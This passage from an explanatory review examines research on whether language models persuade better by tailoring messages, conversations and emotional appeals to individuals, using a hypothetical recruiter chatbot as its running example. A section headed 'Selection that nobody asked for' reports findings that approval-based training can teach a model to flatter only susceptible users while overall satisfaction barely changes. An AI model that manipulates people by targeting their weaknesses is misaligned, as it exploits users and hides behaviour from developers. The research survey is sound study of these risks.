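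To learn how well fear works on someone, the chatbot sometimes has to appeal to it even when pride seems likely to work better. An online shop can run such experiments with little risk because it makes many small sales to the same customer. A recruiter might have only a dozen messages to influence one large decision, and each experiment uses up one of them.

The chatbot also needs a measure of success. Ben might reply at length to every message about the shrinking team because the subject worries him, and still turn the job down. Jaipersaud and colleagues used a probe to track whether someone was being persuaded. In one conversation, its estimate correctly fell as the person refused to donate, but rose again when the conversation closed with friendly phrases such as "Have a nice day!" A recruiter's chatbot that counted politeness as persuasion in this way would learn to stress emotions that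 led people to decline politely.

Old conversations with other people could supply more data, but someone has to label which appeal each message made. Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4 and a person each sort messages from PersuasionForGood into logical, emotional and credibility appeals. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.33, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Distinguishing between specific emotions, such as pride and hope, could well be harder.

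Data of this kind can also make a pairing look effective when it isn't. In two collections of dialogues, Jaipersaud and colleagues found that persuaders made more emotional appeals to people with higher estimated extraversion. They suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to emotion, but the correlation doesn't show whether the appeals worked. Persuaders might make more of them because outgoing people chat more warmly. The researchers also advise caution because their methods disagreed so much about who was extraverted.

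### Selection that nobody asked for

A model might learn to treat people differently even when its developers only want users to be satisfied. In 2024, Williams and colleagues found that training a language model on feedback from simulated users can teach it to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else.

Suppose that 5% of users are easily flattered. Flattering replies get a thumbs-up from 80% of them but only 40% of other users, while plain replies get one from 60% of both groups. A model that flatters everyone gets approval 42% of the time, one that flatters nobody gets it 60% of the time, and one that flatters only the susceptible users gets it 61% of the time. Training that rewards approval would then favour telling the two groups apart, provided that the model can identify susceptible users from what they write. Approval rises by only one percentage point compared with flattering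 nobody, so a developer who looked only at overall satisfaction could easily miss the change.

If some users respond well to fear and others to hope, feedback could train a model to use the emotion that works on each group, even if no one had listed the emotions or measured the users' traits.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found little sign that the models already chose persuasive techniques to suit the way users talked. The opening questions came from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. A language model played users with 15 conversational styles, such as venting, arguing or telling anecdotes. In the main condition, the audited models were not told to persuade. Another model labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply.

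Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the replies and were the most common technique for every user style. The subject of the conversation made a bigger difference. When it was mental health, 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall. The model also mattered. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion about 11 percentage points more often than average. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that a user's style has relatively little influence on which techniques a model uses. If that holds for real users, Ana and Ben would get much the same mix of techniques if they asked the same chatbot about the same job.

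Users' style had some effect on the model's responses. Users who vented got more encouragement and affirmation, and users who told anecdotes got more compliments, by 16 percentage points. Complimenting people for sharing stories is a small response to the individual, although a polite human listener might do the same.

The audit also doesn't contradict the finding by Williams and colleagues. A person's conversational style doesn't necessarily show what they are susceptible to, since someone can argue fiercely and still be easy to flatter. The five models had been through their developers' own training, whereas Williams and colleagues studied the effects of training directly for user approval. And the audit counted techniques such as encouragement and positive emotional appeal, so if a model had appealed to Ana's pride and Ben's hope, both replies could have received the same label.

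The audited models seem to appeal to negative emotions less than people do. Such appeals were about 10 percentage points more common in popular Reddit comments on the same questions than in the models' replies. A recruiter who wanted the chatbot to frighten Ben might therefore have to tell it to do so. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the models relied even more on logic and framing, and the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%.

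## Do single messages that language models tailor to a person persuade better?

A persuader can have a language model write each person a single message to read once. In 2024, three teams tested whether tailoring such messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. Two found that it did, and the third found no advantage over generic messages. The results differ partly because the teams measured different things and made different comparisons. None of them varied which emotion a message evoked, but researchers testing appeals to pride against appeals to fear would also have to choose what to measure and what to compare.

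### Higher ratings for matched messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, reports seven experiments with a total of 1,788 people. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. One pair had an advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the extravert's advertisement. People also favoured advertisements matched to their openness and conscientiousness, but not those matched to their agreeableness.

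A second experiment repeated this with 471 people and tested whether telling them how the advertisements were made changed the result. One group learned nothing about the advertisements, another learned that an AI program had written them, and a third also learned that the program had tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure reliably changed how much people preferred the advertisement that matched their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* later reported a similar result for political advertisements.

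However, the disclosure test was weak. The researchers measured matching with β, the number of standard deviations by which a preference shifts when a trait rises by one standard deviation. For openness, β was 0.16. With about 157 people in each group, only a drop of roughly 0.23 or more would have been statistically significant, so disclosure could have eliminated the effect without the test detecting it. For extraversion (β = 0.29), the test had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a complete loss of the effect. Participants also saw both advertisements in each pair, whereas Ana would never see the message that the recruiter's chatbot wrote for Ben.

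The experiment most relevant to emotion had 192 people compare two messages about exercise, one written for people with a promotion focus and one for people with a prevention focus. Preferences leaned the way regulatory focus theory predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant (β = 0.12, 95% CI −0.03 to 0.27, p = .125). The true effect could be zero or as large as the effects of openness and extraversion on the same people's preferences between sneaker advertisements (both 0.19). The prompts named the focus but didn't ask for any emotion.

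The same 192 people divided 100 points among five speeches in favour of climate action, each based on a different moral value. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but matching on purity or care had no reliable effect. The speeches also gave different reasons for action. For example, the fairness speech discussed harm to low-income communities, while the loyalty speech discussed threats to the places people love.

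When participants saw several iPhone advertisements one at a time, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement written for extraverts. In a later, preregistered experiment, 320 people each saw only one version. Matching the advertisement to the participant still improved ratings of it (β = 0.25), but had almost no effect on what people would pay (β = 0.04). The results for the climate speeches were similar, with a β of 0.23 for ratings and 0.08 for the donations people said they would make.

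The final experiment compared tailored messages with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements to suit each person's most extreme trait. When the researchers had tried giving it the whole profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw a tailored advertisement first were willing to pay $117 more than people who saw a generic one first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements, the difference was $58. For Nike sneakers, tailoring had no reliable benefit.

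Each person saw one of five generic advertisements, chosen at random, so these weren't necessarily the best single appeal. In the published examples for Rome, the generic advertisement has about 70 words and the tailored ones have more than 90. The extravert's version also mentions nightlife and new friends, which the generic one doesn't. Longer text or extra attractions could explain some of the gain.

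*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, tested matching advertisements to readers on openness alone. In each of four studies, British participants rated ten political advertisements on a scale from 1 to 5. In the two studies that used real Facebook advertisements, ratings fell by 0.07 or 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the advertisement's. In the other two, a language model rephrased existing advertisements to suit people high or low in openness. The drop was only 0.03 with ChatGPT and 0.01 with GPT-3, which narrowly missed significance.

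The rephrased advertisements come closer to personalized selection because both versions of each one presumably made much the same argument. The real advertisements also differed in content, and open people may care about different issues from other people. That could explain why the effect was larger for the real advertisements, although the models may also have written rephrased versions that were too similar to each other.

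### No gain over a generic message

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes instead of ratings. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some used the reader's own demographic and political data, some used false data, and some used none. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

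| Issue | Correct data | False data | No data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| China sanctions | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| NATO support | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, though the difference wasn't significant (p = .226). Judging by that p-value, the data fit anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely, but a gain of half a point is still possible.

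More data about the reader didn't clearly help either. Each extra attribute GPT-4 used was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. Tailoring worked better on people aged 46 or older than on younger people, but the researchers found no such differences by gender, education, political affiliation, political engagement or religion.

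They suggest three explanations. The strongest arguments on an issue may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may misjudge what people in a group believe. Or it may be right about the average member but treat all members as alike, so a Democrat who got a message for a stereotypical Democrat might find it off-putting.

The tailoring may also have been too slight to matter. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say the message would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them.

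### Why the 2024 studies disagree

The studies measured different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues asked people to rate how persuasive an advertisement was, and Matz and Teeny's team relied mostly on similar ratings. Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's positions on the issues, which can stay the same even when people rate a message as persuasive.

Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. If ratings affected attitudes only that strongly, a matching effect of 0.25 on ratings would become an effect of about 0.10 on attitudes. The experiment in which 320 people each saw one version was too small to detect an effect of that size, so matching may still have had a small effect on what they would pay.

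The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Most of the experiments with positive results compared matched messages with mismatched ones. By that standard, tailoring would also have succeeded on NATO, where GPT-4's messages moved people by 5.6 points when tailored with correct data and by only 1.0 when tailored with false data. But the untailored message moved them by 8.4 points, so false data made the messages less persuasive and correct data gave no advantage over using none.

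These two differences don't explain everything, because tailored advertisements for Rome beat generic ones. The studies also differed in what they tailored to. Personality may be a better guide than demographics to how someone wants to spend a weekend, and a holiday offers many attractions to choose from. Support for NATO may depend more on arguments that most people find relevant.

Teeny and Matz warned against treating the null result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They said they had never concluded that AI can't make personalized messages more effective, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage on controversial political issues in the United States.

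### Tailoring with the facts held fixed

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) argues that tailoring can fail because it changes what a message is about. In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness, and 189 Chinese adults compared the versions. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, matching worked for only one of the four pairings of trait and topic. Conscientious readers preferred the vaccine message for conscientious people more strongly than other readers did, with a *d* between 0.64 and 0.72 depending on the question.

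For example, the smartwatch advertisement for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments. The one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what it could do. An open person might have liked the style but found few reasons to buy the watch.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had instructions to cover the same main features in both versions. Matching made the messages more persuasive in almost every test with 219 new participants, and the significant effects ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. A third experiment with 210 people added topics such as a music festival and disaster relief, and matching had an effect in 16 of 18 tests.

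Xu and colleagues conclude that matching is more reliable when the core content is fixed. But they compared separate experiments and didn't randomly assign people to messages with fixed or free content. The only significant effect in the first experiment shrank in the second, even though the core content was fixed. Fixing the content could therefore help some pairings and weaken others.

The result is still encouraging for personalized selection, which also gives everyone the same facts. But these messages varied in style, not in which fitting emotion they stressed.

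### When everyone prefers the same version

Participants generally preferred the festival advertisement written for extraverts, the donation appeal for agreeable people and the vaccine message for people low in openness, whatever their own personalities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to topic stereotypes, or shared expectations about what suits a subject. A festival seems sociable, so a sociable advertisement for one seems right even to many reserved people.

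When people share a preference like this, choosing a message for each person can gain little. For the festival, the average preference for the extravert's advertisement was at least 0.65 standard deviations above the neutral point. The largest matching effect in that experiment was a difference of 0.68 standard deviations between the high- and low-scoring halves of the participants. Even if the effect for the festival was that large, the less extraverted half would have been only about 0.34 below the average and would still have preferred the extravert's advertisement by about 0.3 standard deviations. The organizers should therefore probably send it to everyone.

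The same calculation suggests using the agreeable version of the donation appeal for both halves. Matching would help more with bottled water, where participants had no clear shared preference, so the two halves tended to lean in opposite directions. A more precise system might also find a few very reserved people who dislike the festival advertisement written for extraverts.

### Advertisements for neurotic readers

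Neuroticism is the trait persuaders most often connect with fear. Matz and Teeny's team left it out because they expected a message for emotionally stable people to appeal to neurotic people too. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 400 American participants. Each person rated one of four one-line phone advertisements, which either GPT-3.5 or a human had written for either open or neurotic people.

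GPT-3.5's phone advertisement for open people did better with open readers, who rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among other readers. Open readers also liked the phone more and were more interested in learning about it. The model's advertisement for neurotic people did no better with neurotic readers, who rated their intention to buy at 3.77, compared with 4.15 among other readers, a difference that chance could explain. The human-written advertisement for neurotic people did no better with them either.

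These comparisons are between different readers of the same advertisement. Open people may be keener on new phones whatever the advertisement says, and neurotic people may be more cautious about buying anything. If so, the experiment would exaggerate the benefit of matching on openness and could hide a benefit of matching on neuroticism. The researchers could have tested whether open readers also rated the advertisements tailored to neurotic people higher.

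Meguellati and colleagues suggest that neurotic people may avoid messages that touch on their anxieties. But they only prompted GPT-3.5 to target people with the trait, not to frighten them, and a one-line advertisement could just as well have reassured them. The experiment therefore doesn't support matching messages to neuroticism, but it also doesn't show whether fear of a real danger, such as Ben's shrinking team, would persuade neurotic people.

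Participants also chose their favourite from all four advertisements. They chose one of the two made for open people 58% of the time, so an advertiser limited to one message would probably do best with one of those. In a second study, 800 people chose between advertisements by humans and by newer AI systems, all made without information about the viewer. They chose the AI advertisements 59.1% of the time. A persuader may therefore gain a good deal from improving a generic message before trying to tailor it.

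### Small donations of real money

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations as well as ratings. Each participant had a bonus of 10 cents to keep or divide among six charities that fund cancer research. Participants read one short post for each charity, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was falsely personalized, meaning it was tailored to a different kind of person.

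In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, while false personalization reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. Tailored posts received about 23% more than generic ones, a difference of only a quarter of a cent.

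The model's posts were the same in both experiments, so better writing by GPT-4.5 can't explain the new gain. The human writers changed from students with training in behavioural science to members of the public, who wrote tailored posts for people like themselves and could win $10 for the most effective ones. Perhaps these writers knew better what would persuade such readers. But the 13.7% combines human and AI posts, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much tailoring helped each kind.

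Readers in the second experiment rated the model's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). They gave only 4.55 to its falsely personalized posts, which got the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity all wrong. If a system sent the right tailored post to 80% of readers and a falsely personalized one to the rest, the average rating would be about 4.85, slightly worse than if everyone got a generic post. Real mistakes may do less harm, since they may not get all four traits wrong.

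This is the only experiment in the group that recorded a decision about real money. That decision is still very different from deciding to move abroad, because giving away a few cents costs very little. Caffier and colleagues allowed writers to use emotional language but didn't control which emotions they evoked.

### Changing the emotion but not the argument

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, come closer to isolating emotional emphasis. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English or German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same question, but one was more emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the more emotional argument to evoke less emotion and the other to evoke more, while keeping the meaning. People who checked a sample of 50 rewrites rated their similarity in content to the originals at 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant that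 only minor details differed.

Readers then judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, before and after the rewriting. In 54% to 62% of cases, depending on where the arguments came from, the ranking didn't change. In arguments from parliamentary debates, stronger emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In a German collection of arguments about subjects such as health, law and finance, stronger emotion hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

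Emotion may have had an effect even when the ranking didn't change. If one argument is much stronger than the other, more emotion could make the weaker one more convincing without putting it ahead. Some of the changes in ranking may also come from readers judging inconsistently. The results show that emotion often didn't decide which argument ranked higher, but they don't measure how much it persuaded anyone.

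Readers also disagreed a lot, with all five people who judged a pair giving the same answer in at most 16% of cases. But disagreement alone doesn't show that readers differ in stable or predictable ways. Showing that would require testing the same readers repeatedly, as Kaptein and Eckles did.

Chen and Eger varied the strength of emotion but not its kind, and didn't separate justified emotions from unjustified ones. They cite earlier research in which joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. In their own experiment, GPT-4o rewrote arguments without tailoring them to individual readers.

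A researcher could adapt the two-phase test that Tappin and colleagues ran on political advertisements. A model would rewrite one job offer to stress pride, hope or fear while stating the same facts, and the researcher would then test the versions the same way.

### How rarely researchers personalize

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. On average, language models and people were about equally persuasive. But only one of the twelve comparisons used personalization, and it had 300 participants, less than 2% of the total. All seven single-message comparisons used generic messages.

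The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues makes personalized experiments look rarer than they are, because it only included studies that compared a model with human persuaders. None of the three 2024 studies of tailored messages is in it. Its search also ended in May 2025, before the experiments with vaccine messages and charity posts came out. Its one personalized comparison came from live debates, in which GPT-4 could respond to what each person said.

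## Does tailoring help in a live conversation, and does emotion do the work?

A "generic" chatbot, which is given no data about the person it talks to, can still start tailoring its messages once that person replies. If Ben types that his team has just lost two people, any competent language model will probably mention job security. Most experiments on tailored conversation give the chatbot data about some participants but not others, so they measure how much the data help beyond what people reveal in the conversation anyway.

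That may be only a small part of the benefit of choosing per person. In the earlier example, choosing among four emotions added about 0.93 points when predictions correlated at 0.3 with the true effects. Suppose a chatbot can predict that well from Ben's replies alone, and a file on him raises the correlation to 0.35. Choosing then adds about 1.08 points, so comparing the chatbot with and without the file would show a gain of only 0.15 points. To detect the rest, researchers would need another chatbot that stressed the same emotion with everyone, whatever they said.

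### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side, writing an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, with three or four minutes for each. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

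When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent without it in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. This percentage comes from an odds ratio. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent were 1.81 times as high against GPT-4 (1.81/(1 + 1.81) = 64.4%). But this comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without the information wasn't reliably more persuasive than people, and people did no better with it.

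Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of tailoring. The article originally reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = .07). By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the information would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it in about 60% of cases where the two differ, with a confidence interval from 49% to 69%. Each version took part in only 150 debates, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

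The short format may also have made the information unusually valuable. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage and had two chances to respond to what the participant wrote. In a longer conversation, it could have learned more from the participant directly.

If the information helped, it probably wasn't by making GPT-4's texts more emotional. Their emotional tone was very similar with and without the information, and they relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge in both cases. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues with different people. In the recruiter example, that would mean telling Ana about promotions and Ben about pensions, which changes the facts as well as the emphasis. However, their measure of tone might miss a change from pride to hope, since both are pleasant.

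### What personal data add to a free conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had no fixed stages. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

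The models were more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.94 points more. A message by the newer GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by 3.60 points more. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages designed to make people think harder about an issue, so the benefit may depend on how the model uses the conversation.

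Data about the participant added much less. The table compares it with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, with openly available models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
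| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.50 |

A reward model is a separate model that scores possible replies, here by their predicted persuasiveness. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score.

The average conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points without personal data and by about 0.4 points more with it (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), an increase of about 5%. This is strong evidence of a real effect, though no method of using the data added more than 1 point. But the chatbots' data included each participant's initial attitude and reasons for it, which people would often have explained during the conversation anyway.

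The researchers conclude that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. In terms of the earlier formula, they attribute the small gain to a low *s*, the spread of effects between people. The gain would also be small if *r* were low, meaning the chatbots were bad at working out from the data what would persuade each person. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

The researchers also didn't test letting a chatbot choose a persuasion strategy for each person. They assigned strategies at random, and the reward model chose only among replies written under the same strategy. If a chatbot was told to tell stories, the reward model could pick the best story for Ana, but it couldn't switch her to a conversation based on facts. The researchers expect a reward model that could choose between strategies to do better.

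### Donations after a personalized conversation

White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, had 1,952 people divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. Beforehand, some talked with a language model that personalized its case for the foundation, some read a fixed message written by a model, and some had a control conversation. Compared with the control group, the personalized conversation raised donations to the foundation by 46.6% and the fixed message by 28.7%.

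The study can't show how much of this difference came from personalization, because no participants had a persuasive conversation that wasn't personalized. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a fixed message, and personal data accounted for little of that advantage. If the same ratio held for donations, a non-personalized persuasive conversation would have raised them by about 43%, close to the increase White and colleagues found. The ratio for political opinions may not apply to charity, but it shows that the result can be explained without any benefit from personalization.

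### Facts and attitudes

Personal data add little to the persuasiveness of these conversations. The best-supported explanation for why the conversations change political attitudes is the amount of information they contain.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each model received one of eight instructions, the simplest of which was to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which beat the simplest one by 2.29 points. The second most effective beat it by 1.37 points, so storytelling, another of the eight, can't have beaten it by more than that.

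Models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were less persuasive than models given the simplest instruction. In moral reframing, a persuader presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the listener's own experiences and listens without judging. Both normally involve finding out what someone cares about, so trying to tailor its approach in these ways doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive.

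Models were more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. If the claims caused the difference, all the personal data added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information made more of its claims inaccurate but didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

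Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a similar pattern when they compared AI systems with skilled people. Their human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, who had paid time to research the issues and could win up to £1,000, moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

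The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In a second study, the researchers limited some AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and 43 of the debaters returned after practising against an AI system. The limited systems made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. They tied with the returning debaters, whereas the unlimited systems beat those debaters by 4.1 points.

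This is good evidence that AI's advantage depends on how much it can write, but weaker evidence that information matters more than emotion. The researchers had told all the AI systems in these studies to persuade by providing information, so we don't know how well a system told to appeal to emotion would have done. The limit also restricted everything else that takes time and words, such as telling a story or responding to someone's worries. It reduced how much participants felt they had learned by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, and how well understood they felt by 6.8 points.

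The number of claims can't explain everything either. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies they went from roughly 3 claims to 4.6. The limited AI systems made more than twice as many claims but were no more persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, or done something else that helped. They might have been better at choosing what to tell a particular person, but the study didn't test this.

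In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Since the persuaders chose their own approach, the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if a good storyteller had stuck to facts.

Information and emotion also overlap. "Your team will shrink next year" is a claim that anyone can check, and it also frightens Ben. A fitting emotion needs a basis in the facts, so a persuader who evokes only fitting emotions will often do so by stating facts. A study that counts claims would attribute the whole effect to information, even if Ben changed his mind because he was afraid.

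### Covering everything instead of choosing

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or it might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the last reason is right, a persuader can partly replace tailoring by making more claims.

Suppose each claim a chatbot makes has a 5% chance of convincing Ben. If it makes 12 claims, there is a 46% chance that at least one convinces him. If it knows Ben well enough to double each claim's chance to 10%, this rises to 72%. With 37 claims, the chance is already 85% when the chatbot knows nothing about him, and knowing him raises it to 98%. Tailoring therefore adds 26 percentage points when the chatbot makes 12 claims, but only 13 when it makes 37.

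The same could apply to emotions. A chatbot that talks with Ben for long enough can mention the shrinking team, the better work and the company's high opinion of him, then continue with whichever subject he responds to. It may not matter much that it didn't know which emotion to try first. But this only works for emotions that favour the job, because trying every emotion would also make Ben think about his mother.

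A recruiter may also run out of relevant facts. There are hundreds of facts about asylum policy or electoral reform, but perhaps only ten about one job offer that matter to Ben. A truthful chatbot that can't persuade him by adding more facts has to rely more on which ones it emphasizes. Personalized selection might therefore help more with personal decisions than with the political issues that researchers usually study.

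### Getting people to act

Information seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as ending the suffering of mother pigs or allowing asylum seekers to work. The second of their two experiments collected 9,950 responses and compared eight strategies with a conversation about a neutral subject.

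Two of the strategies relied directly on emotion. In one, the model tried to evoke empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice. In the other, it led people to imagine how they would regret not acting. Both made people more likely to sign, but two other strategies had larger effects. Planning when and how to sign raised signing by 21.2 percentage points, and leading people through increasingly specific promises raised it by 20.6. Information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy, although it was among the best at changing attitudes.

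The models seemed to evoke the intended feelings and thoughts. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce, and each strategy generally scored highest on its own target. A failure to evoke emotion therefore probably doesn't explain why the emotional strategies fell short.

The remaining strategy comes closest to personalized selection. The model received descriptions of all the others and could use any of them, or none, as the conversation developed. This strategy raised signing by 23.7 points, 2.5 points more than the best single strategy. With about 1,000 people per strategy, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, it might come from combining strategies, such as giving everyone both outrage and a plan, rather than from working out who needed which. The model also chose among broad strategies,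 not among specific emotions such as pride, hope and fear.

The strategies' effects on attitudes didn't predict their effects on signing. With only eight strategies, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but a similar analysis of 15 conditions in the first experiment found no correlation either. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who did. If a recruiter's candidates responded the same way, Ben might first need a reason to want the job, while Ana might already want it and need a push to accept. That fits Brader's suggestion that campaigns use different emotions on supporters and opponents, although the petition study doesn't show that different emotions suit the two groups.

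Facts can also produce feelings when the aim is to get people to act. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either a professional fundraiser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

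People also reported that the model affected them more emotionally than the fundraisers did, and made them expect more regret if they didn't give. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, because the model scored higher on every other mechanism too. Even so, the conversations clearly involved emotion, although the model was instructed to use facts. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A recruiter might not need the effect to last, because someone who accepts a job abroad usually decides only once.

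### Emotional and rational fundraisers

Other experiments varied how emotional a chatbot was. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç and colleagues had 360 people talk for three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Emotional versions used personal stories, grief and joy, while rational ones used statistics and research. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

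Donations didn't differ reliably between the emotional and rational versions, though people thought the rational versions were more competent. People felt worse after talking with a pessimistic version and trusted it slightly less, but if anything they gave it more money (p = .05).

The pessimistic versions come close to selective salience, because they were told to focus on loss and death and never mention hope. But the researchers also told every version to invent realistic data and stories, so the facts weren't the same for everyone, and we can't say whether the emotions fitted.

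The experiment also did not clearly separate emotional from rational appeals. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked with a pessimistic, rational version recognized it as rational. The researchers suggest that pessimism may itself come across as emotional. If so, the experiment partly compared two kinds of emotional appeal.

Genç and colleagues' results also suggest that systems that learn from conversations could be misled by people's moods. People who felt better after the chat tended to give €0.52 more for each point on the mood scale. The pessimistic versions lowered mood by 1.85 points, so this correlation predicts that people would give them about €0.96 less, but they didn't. A recruiter's chatbot that learned that cheerful candidates often accept might stop appealing to fear, even if fear would persuade Ben.

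An earlier experiment by Genç and colleagues also compared optimistic and pessimistic fundraising chatbots. *The Bots of Persuasion* summarizes it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one summary, people were more inclined to donate after talking with the optimistic chatbot. In the other, the chatbot's attitude affected trust but not donations. The experiment did not tailor the tone to each person.

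*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared emotional and logical appeals from charity chatbots with and without human features such as a name. Participants preferred the chatbot that used logical appeals and had no human features. The study had only 76 participants across four versions, or about 19 for each, which is too few to establish much about emotional appeals in general.

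### A test of emotional selection

People who think personalized selection works can reply that researchers in these experiments never had a chatbot choose the emotion that would persuade each person most. In some experiments, they gave a model personal data and told it to personalize, without specifying emotion. In others, they made a chatbot more or less emotional with everyone.

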